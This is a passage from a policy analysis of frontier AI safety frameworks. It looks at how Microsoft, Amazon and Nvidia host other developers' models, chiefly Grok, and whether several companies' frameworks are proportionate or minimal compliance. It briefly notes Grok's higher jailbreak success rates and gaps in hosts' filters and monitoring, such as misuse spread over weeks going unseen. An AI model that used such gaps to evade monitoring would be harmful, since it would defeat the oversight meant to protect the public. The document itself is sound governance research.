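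The Commission does not name any company it has talked to, so a lack of public cases could mean that companies are complying or that the AI Office is still pressing them in private. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the AI Office's first months of enforcement will shape whether companies take the Code seriously or treat it as a "voluntary gesture".

In California, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and he is not known to have sued any of the nine companies. xAI's model cards would be an obvious first place to look for violations. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new frontier model. xAI published the card for Grok 4.5 six days after the model, and there is no known card for Grok 4.7. Neither fact proves a violation, because xAI could have published the required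 information in another document, and it has not disclosed whether the models used more than 10^26 operations in training.

New York cannot enforce its law until January, and both state laws face federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). If a challenge succeeded, American companies could again be free to ignore their own frameworks at home, but EU rules would still apply to covered models they offer in the EU.

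## Models that Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia host for others

Microsoft and Amazon sell access to many models that their safety frameworks do not cover, including some that are more capable than their own. Microsoft tests some of these models before selling them. It found two versions of xAI's Grok less safe than the other models it sells directly, published that finding, and sold them anyway. Amazon sells one of those two versions and does not seem to have published any safety test of it.

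### What the frameworks leave out

Amazon's framework applies only to frontier models "developed by Amazon". Microsoft says its framework "governs first party frontier model development", and the framework covers another company's model only after heavy fine-tuning. Neither framework requires the company to check a model it only hosts against its capability thresholds.

The effect is clearest on Amazon's Bedrock platform, which has offered both Amazon's own Nova models and Grok. Amazon ran its large uplift study on Nova 2.0 Lite under the framework. The framework did not require Amazon to test Grok 4.6, which scored more than twice as high as Nova 2.0 Lite on the same virology test.

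Microsoft's wider responsible AI programme fills part of the gap. Microsoft writes in *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) that it reviewed every flagship model it added to its Azure OpenAI service, which sells OpenAI's models. It also reviews its own applications, which it notes may combine its models with other companies'. But these reviews do not include the framework's published thresholds or its promise to pause.

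### Grok on Microsoft's Foundry

Microsoft divides the more than 1,900 models in its Foundry catalogue into two classes. It sells the first class directly, under its own terms, after an internal review. The second class is much larger and comes from partners and the public. It includes Anthropic's Claude and open models from the Hugging Face website. Microsoft states that it has not evaluated the models in this second class.

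Grok is in the first class. Dataconomy (2025) reported that Microsoft spent July 2025 trying to make Grok 4 misbehave, just after Grok's antisemitic posts, and offered it only in a restricted preview. Microsoft typically released new OpenAI models the day they came out, but Grok 4 did not reach Foundry until September. The tests, the posts or both may explain the delay. Microsoft is not known to have delayed one of its own models in this way.

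Later versions also did badly. In February 2026, *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives* (Moneypenny, 2026) announced the general release of Grok 4 and warned that the newer Grok 4.1 Fast might be more likely than other models to produce explicit or harmful content. Microsoft added a safety prompt to Grok 4.1 that customers cannot disable.

Microsoft used firmer language for the next two versions, Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3. Its catalogue pages, *grok-4-20-reasoning* and *grok-4.3*, describe both models as "less safe" than the others it had evaluated and sold directly. They were more likely to produce hateful, sexual or violent content, and jailbreaks succeeded significantly more often. Microsoft requires customers to use its content filters and a safety message with both models, but warns that these "will probably not mitigate all the risks". Grok 4.20 is on general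 release, and Grok 4.3 is listed as a preview. Foundry has since added Grok 4.6, according to xAI's *Grok 4.6 is now available via Microsoft Foundry*.

Microsoft's findings are credible because a seller has little reason to criticise models it sells. They also show that a poor result does not keep a model out of the catalogue. However, the findings are mainly about offensive content. Microsoft has not published a rating of how much any version of Grok helps with weapons or cyberattacks, although its framework has a scale for both.

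The jailbreak result is the most relevant to severe risks, because xAI relies on refusals and filters to keep dangerous knowledge from users. It is unclear whether xAI's separate filters for biological and chemical weapons still run when another company hosts the model. If they do not, Grok could be less safe on Foundry or Bedrock than xAI's published test results suggest.

#### Filters, monitoring and removal

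Foundry's default filters detect hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Microsoft does not list CBRN weapons or cyberattacks among these categories, and the filters might not detect instructions for growing a pathogen. Customers can also switch the filters off for many of the models that Microsoft runs for them. If this applies to Grok, Microsoft relies on customers to follow the contract that requires them to use the filters.

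Microsoft's systems and staff also analyse prompts and answers from the models it sells directly for harmful content and signs of misuse. Some corporate customers can apply to modify this monitoring. For previews, authorised Microsoft employees can review data that its automated systems have flagged.

Customers must also follow xAI's acceptable use policy. Microsoft gives xAI the right to enforce it, but xAI can do so only if it learns about misuse.

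Microsoft says it retires old models when newer versions replace them. It does not seem to have published a rule for withdrawing a model that turns out to be dangerous, though it could probably still withdraw one.

#### Claude as a comparison

Microsoft does not evaluate Claude and leaves much more of the work to its developer, Anthropic. It refers to "Anthropic's accountability for the model and its outputs". InfoQ (2026) reports that automatic safeguards can send flagged content to Anthropic's safety staff, even when Claude runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

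This gives the people who know the model best a chance to notice misuse, but it can cost sales. InfoQ quotes a practitioner whose client, a large Dutch bank, does not allow the use of Claude through Foundry because of how the service handles data. A host that wants banks as customers therefore has a commercial reason to limit monitoring.

The developer can also keep a model off the platform. Virtualization Review (2026) reported in June that Microsoft was promoting Claude on Foundry without Anthropic's two top models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It linked the uncertainty about their availability to safety, capacity and government oversight.

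### Grok on Amazon's Bedrock

xAI joined Bedrock on 15 June 2026 with Grok 4.3, one of the two models that Microsoft called less safe. In AWS's *Grok 4.3 from xAI now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2026), Amazon's cloud business recommended the model for customer support, web development, case law research and questions about financial documents.

Grok 4.6 followed on 19 August (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock now supports SpaceXAI Grok 4.6 with Cross Region Inferencing*, 2026), a week after SpaceXAI released it. Nine days later, AWS (2026) added it to GovCloud, its separate cloud for US government work. Amazon may have tested the model before its release, but a week would be very little time for a study like the one it ran on Nova.

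Amazon writes that Bedrock does not store or review customers' prompts and answers, and never shares them with the companies whose models it hosts. Amazon also has teams that use automated systems, human monitoring and outside reports to find abuse across its cloud and block offenders. Both statements can be true if software checks each prompt without storing it. But such software would have difficulty detecting someone who spread questions about a pathogen over several weeks, and xAI could not detect them either because it does not see the prompts.

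This is good for privacy, and many businesses would not use Bedrock without it. But Amazon may be the only company able to detect misuse of Grok on Bedrock, and it has chosen to monitor very little.

| Step | Grok 4.3 on Foundry | Claude on Foundry | Grok on Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's own tests | Found it "less safe" than other models | None | None published |
| Developer's tests | xAI's model card | Anthropic's model cards and Risk Reports | xAI's model cards |
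| Filters | Microsoft's filters and a safety message required | Anthropic's automatic safeguards | No default filters known |
| Monitoring | Microsoft | Anthropic reviews flagged content | Amazon, without storing prompts |
| Rules of use | Microsoft's and xAI's | Anthropic's | Licence terms linked from the model's page |
| Published rule for withdrawing an unsafe model | None known | None known | None known |

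The last column is partly based on AWS's *Grok 4.6*, a product page that lists the model as active, with no end date.

Contracts and product pages are good evidence of what a company has promised its customers and who may enforce the rules, but poor evidence of how often anyone enforces them. The agreements between hosts and developers are private, so Amazon's agreement with xAI could allow thorough testing and immediate withdrawal or restrict both. Amazon may also have tested Grok without publishing the results, so the blanks in the table do not prove that it did nothing.

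### Nvidia's downloads and packaged models

Nvidia has less control over its models after release because it lets people download many of them. For example, it offers Nemotron 3 Super both as a trial service and as a download, and tells developers to do additional testing before they build it into a product (NVIDIA, 2026). Nvidia can withdraw the trial service but not the copies that people have already downloaded.

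Nvidia also packages specialised models for others to host. Microsoft lists Nvidia's packages of ProteinMPNN, RFDiffusion and OpenFold2 among Foundry's partner models. Academic groups developed the original models, which design proteins or predict their structure. The models are valuable for medicine, but it is hard to tell who is responsible for them, because Microsoft does not evaluate partner models and it is unclear whether Nvidia applies its risk scores to models it only packages.

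### The joint review by Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models. Futurum Group's *Microsoft’s AI Safety Policies* quotes a Microsoft statement from before the first AI safety summit in 2023, which said the two companies had together defined capability thresholds. The board would review a model that reached one, and assess its capabilities, before the model's first release or before Microsoft put it into a product.

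In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell testified that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board had evaluated it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she did not think the model posed a huge risk, but wanted the companies to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful.

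It is unclear whether the board still exists. Microsoft's February 2026 framework mentions neither the board nor OpenAI. In a joint statement that month (OpenAI, 2026), Microsoft and OpenAI said that OpenAI's new funding and partners had not changed the terms of the two companies' relationship, but this would have preserved the board only if it was still operating then. Each company now has its own framework, so separate reviews may have replaced the joint one.

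If the board has closed, that is a loss, because it gave the developer and the host one set of thresholds and avoided much of the duplication of separate reviews. Its weakness was that Microsoft could apparently release a model without waiting for the board.

### Whether the host should test too

Hosts have good reasons to leave most testing to the developer, which can test versions of the model that hosts may never receive. Repeating the tests would also be expensive. If a developer and three hosts each ran an uplift study with 800 people, they would need 3,200 participants to answer much the same question.

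Hosts with different thresholds could also make conflicting decisions about the same model. Microsoft and Amazon sell competing models, so a developer might suspect that a host had failed its model for commercial reasons.

However, a host's testing is duplication only if the developer has already done the same testing. A host that ran an uplift study on Grok would not repeat anything xAI has published. A host could also avoid most duplication by accepting a developer's tests when they are thorough and public, and running its own only when they are not.

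The host can also monitor how customers use the model, close an abuser's account, and stop offering the model altogether, which the developer may be unable to do. xAI depends on Amazon to monitor how customers use xAI's models on Bedrock.

#### When the developer's framework is weak or missing

Microsoft passes much of the remaining responsibility to customers, telling them to evaluate Grok for their own purposes and add suitable protections before using it in a product. This makes sense for offensive content, since a shop can check whether its support chatbot insults people. It makes much less sense for weapons, because few customers could test whether Grok helps people build them, and a customer who wants to build a weapon will not add protections against it.

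Mistral's case is more awkward because it has not published a safety framework. Microsoft sells some of Mistral's models directly, under terms that forbid "any vulnerability, penetration, or similar testing" and bypassing moderation. Taken literally, these terms could prohibit the jailbreak tests that Microsoft encourages customers to run. Microsoft's own review would then be the main check, and the criteria for passing it are not public.

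Other developers on Foundry restrict use more strictly. Meta prohibits customers from using its Llama models for activities covered by US laws on biological and chemical weapons, if those activities risk death or injury. Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, requires customers to filter or review what its models produce and to monitor for abuse. These terms give a company grounds to cut off a customer but do little to stop someone already planning a serious crime.

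Hosting an open model that anyone can download elsewhere adds convenience and computing power but usually little new danger. Hosting a capable closed model from a developer with a weak framework can add more, because the model would be harder to get if the host refused it. Grok is such a model, and xAI no longer publishes the thresholds Grok must stay below.

Microsoft and Amazon profit from selling Grok and could refuse to sell it, so they share responsibility for what it enables. A reasonable minimum would be to apply their own thresholds to any highly capable closed model whose developer does not publish adequate ones. Microsoft already tests Grok and would mainly need to add tests for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. Amazon would have to evaluate Grok 4.6 roughly as it evaluated Nova 2.0 Lite.

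## Whether a lighter framework is proportionate or minimal compliance

Among the larger companies in the wider group of signatories, Microsoft has the most proportionate framework. The published frameworks of Nvidia and xAI are closer to minimal compliance, and the verdicts on Cohere and Amazon are mixed. The companies' own descriptions don't help distinguish proportionate frameworks from minimal ones. Microsoft calls its framework "targeted and proportional", Nvidia describes a "structured and proportionate approach", and xAI refers to safeguards "proportionate to the level of risk".

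### A test that outsiders can apply

Proportionality means that the burden of safety measures matches the risk. It is an ordinary principle of risk management, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out. A company with a proportionate framework does three things that outsiders can observe:

- It explains why its models pose little risk, in a form that someone could check.
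- It names what would change that.
- It does more when the change happens.

A minimally compliant framework meets the wording of the Seoul commitments, but no test result would require the company to do anything it would not have done anyway.

The difference between a proportionate framework and minimal compliance may not show for some time. Suppose two small developers each publish a two-page framework and do very little testing. One writes that its best model scores 35% on a coding benchmark and that it will run full tests at 50%. The other promises "appropriate safeguards". They behave identically for a year, and then both have models that score 60%. If both still do very little testing, only the first developer has clearly broken its commitment.

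This test does not depend on a company's motives. A vague framework does not constrain a company, even if the company wrote it out of honest caution. A framework can also bind a company on some risks but not others.

### The argument for proportionality

The argument that a lighter framework is proportionate has four premises: weaker models add little danger, testing is expensive, businesses use models in controlled settings, and uniform duties favour large companies.

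A weaker model could add danger even when stronger models are on sale, because the stronger ones often refuse dangerous requests. Its uplift should be measured against the best model that will actually answer, and a mediocre model with poor safeguards could itself be the best one that does.

Followers also catch up quickly. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, put the best downloadable models four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026. The lag in hacking ability was six to seven months in October. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks, compared with four to six on public ones, perhaps because developers tune their models for tests they can see.

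These figures describe the fastest followers, and Cohere or Magic may be much slower. But a model can be dangerous even if it trails the leading ones. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, the leading downloadable model for hacking, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

A small training run doesn't reliably indicate a weak model either. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about an eleventh of Epoch's speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5. Yet Kimi scored 148 on Epoch's general index, and GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150. Epoch's estimate puts Kimi below the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk.

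The best tests are expensive, and a company of Magic's size could not easily repeat Amazon's largest uplift study. But public benchmarks are cheap compared with training a model, and writing down the score that would trigger more testing costs almost nothing. Cost is also a weak reason for Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia or SpaceX to have a lighter framework, because they can afford the expensive tests.

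**Businesses use models in controlled settings.** This makes misuse less likely than in a public chatbot, as Cohere argued, but releasing a model's weights openly removes that protection. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such a release as irreversible. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters many casual users, but the developer cannot make people install a fix.

Open models can also have much the same dangerous knowledge as closed ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its leading closed model in the company's tests of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI ran these tests before release, when it could still have withheld the weights. A company that relies on controlled settings should run at least comparable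 tests before it lets people download a model.

**Uniform duties favour large companies.** A set of tests that costs $2 million takes up 2% of a $100 million development budget but only 0.02% of a $10 billion one, so strict rules could drive out small developers and leave a few large ones in control. This is a good reason to share tests or make them cheaper, but a weak reason to have no threshold that triggers them. The Seoul commitments let each company set its own thresholds and choose its own tests, so the duties are not uniform in this way. The danger of a model also doesn't depend on the size of its developer.

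Together, the premises can justify light testing for a developer that is behind, but not leaving out the explanation. The case for light testing may also weaken over time. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) finds that the performance of cheap and expensive models converges in the long run on a few common measures.

### The argument for minimal compliance

Critics can point to late drafts, thresholds beyond reach, conditional verbs and definitions that exclude a company's own models.

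Microsoft and Amazon published just before the deadline, and xAI published a draft on the day. This timing is only weak evidence that the companies wrote their frameworks because they had to, since most people finish work near a deadline and a text written for a deadline can still be good. xAI's failure to meet a later deadline is stronger evidence, because xAI chose that date itself.

A threshold that a model crosses only when it can already cause a catastrophe will constrain nothing until it is almost too late. Amazon's CBRN threshold is the best example. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that most companies use slight variations on the same biological threshold, which is met when a model significantly helps people with limited expertise to "obtain, produce, or deploy" a threat. Amazon's threshold covers the same subject but is stricter, because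 the model must enable a non-expert to "reliably produce *and* deploy" a weapon, while the common version requires neither reliability nor both steps.

In December 2025, xAI wrote that it "utilizes" public benchmarks for weapons-related risks and named four. In June 2026, it wrote that it "may utilize" public and internal benchmarks, and named none. A company could comply with the newer wording without running any benchmarks.

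There is a reasonable legal case for a lighter framework, since California can now penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework. Even a leading lab like OpenAI covers specific regulatory obligations in a separate public governance document, while its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond the law. But this also shows that a company can address its lawyers' concerns without giving up its main framework.

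Nvidia could match the world's best model every year and never have a frontier model under the definition that Simkin and colleagues give. The argument for such a narrow definition is that new dangers usually appear first in the most capable models, so it directs effort to where it matters most. This is reasonable for a company that is far behind, but not for one that releases weights close to the frontier, because its users may get dangerous abilities without the leading company's safeguards.

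#### What the immature science excuses

Companies can also answer most of these charges by saying that nobody yet knows how to measure the risks well. Ziosi and colleagues help judge this defense by separating problems on which experts lack consensus from those on which experts agree but companies have failed to act on that consensus.

Researchers have not settled how much uplift is "meaningful" or how to test for loss of control, so it would be unfair to call a company minimally compliant merely because it has no precise number for either. But a company does not need a scientific advance to name the person who approves a release, publish a benchmark score or explain why a model is out of scope. Stelling and colleagues found that a company could score three times the median by copying the best existing practice on each point, so immature science explains only part of the gap.

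### What a short but binding framework could contain

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is an example framework for developers well behind the leaders. A developer using it treats its models as safe with respect to catastrophic risk only while they score below set limits on general benchmarks and on inexpensive tests of dangerous abilities, and have had no special training on chemical or biological data. If any of these conditions fails, stricter measures take effect immediately.

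METR leaves the limits blank. The table fills in three hypothetical ones and applies them to published scores.

| Test | Hypothetical limit | Human experts | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing protocols (ProtocolQA) | 60% | 79% | 48% | 49% | 76% |
| Finding protocol mistakes (BioLP-bench) | 30% | 38% | 23% | 24% | 47% |
| Hacking without guidance (Cybench) | 25% | No figure | 2.5% | 10% | 43% |

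Grok 4 would exceed all three limits and need full testing, while the two Amazon models would exceed none. This order of priority is roughly right. But Amazon's larger study found that Nova 2.0 Lite helped people plan radiological attacks, which these tests would have missed. A company using this approach should therefore run a deeper test occasionally.

The other duties are also modest. A named person or team runs the tests, and the company publishes the scores with each release. Every three to six months, it gives an outside auditor its scores and an estimate of when it will reach the limits. Staff can report breaches anonymously.

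Once a model exceeds a limit, the company has to test it thoroughly, and an outside organisation helps the company decide which dangerous abilities it can rule out. The company repeats this at least every six months and whenever it trains a model with four times as much effective computing power. If it cannot confirm within four weeks that its security is adequate, it halts further frontier development.

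METR's *Published company policies* describes such drafts as illustrative, not as recommendations, and a company could reasonably choose other tests or intervals. The example still shows that a framework can require little of a company at first and impose most of its binding obligations only if the company's models improve.

### The test applied to five companies

**Cohere** gave real reasons for its light approach, citing controlled business use and weak evidence for catastrophic risks. But it didn't say what change would trigger new tests, and it has since offered its most powerful model for download without, as far as is known, revising the framework. Its rule against regressions does constrain it on ordinary harms, such as biased output. The framework was therefore partly proportionate in February 2025, but on severe risks it is now close to minimal compliance.

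**Nvidia**'s brief explanation was that it had no frontier models under development. It also said that if a model shows frontier capabilities before release, it will initially restrict access to the weights to essential staff. That is a real constraint, but the definition of a frontier model makes it very unlikely to apply. Nemotron 3 Ultra's coding score of 89% would probably exceed any limit set near the 49% that METR lists for a leading model of 2024, although the two scores come from different versions of the test. Light treatment may still have been right, but without a published risk score, there is no public evidence that the decision came from the framework. As a public constraint, the framework is mostly minimal compliance.

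**Amazon** does not explain why its models pose little risk, and its thresholds for weapons and automated research would constrain it very late. Its practice is better than its written framework. It ran a much larger study on Nova 2.0 Lite than on Nova Premier, and it strengthened its filters in response to a danger below its threshold, as a proportionate system should. However, Amazon now releases open weights and is not known to have revised the framework to account for them. The overall picture is mixed, and Ergo is the harder case. An evaluation of Ergo as detailed as those for Nova would be good evidence that Amazon's practice is keeping up with its models.

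**Microsoft's** framework is proportionate in structure, with light screening first and heavier duties only for advanced models. Microsoft says it wants to avoid burdening less capable models. The main weakness is in how the framework selects models for scrutiny. Microsoft no longer defines the "frontier capabilities" that lead to deeper tests, and it ties the framework's scope to laws that rely heavily on training compute, which Kimi K2.5 shows can be a poor guide. It also has not published a screening result for MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft has yet to show publicly that the framework works, and MAI-Base-2 should provide a much better test of that.

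**xAI** cannot justify a lighter framework by arguing that its models are weaker. On Epoch's index, Grok 4 scored 147, level with OpenAI's o3 and three points below GPT-5, which came out a month later. Epoch's speculative estimate of its training compute is 5 × 10^26 operations, five times California's threshold. A proportionate framework for xAI would therefore look much like those of the leading labs. The limits in its 2025 framework could have stopped a release, though the company released a model that exceeded one of them. The public June 2026 version doesn't specify any result that would be unacceptable. xAI may have given the EU's AI Office a stricter version, and in the company's own tests its latest models reliably refuse dangerous biology questions. Even so, the public framework is minimal compliance, and xAI has less reason than any other company in this group to have a light one.
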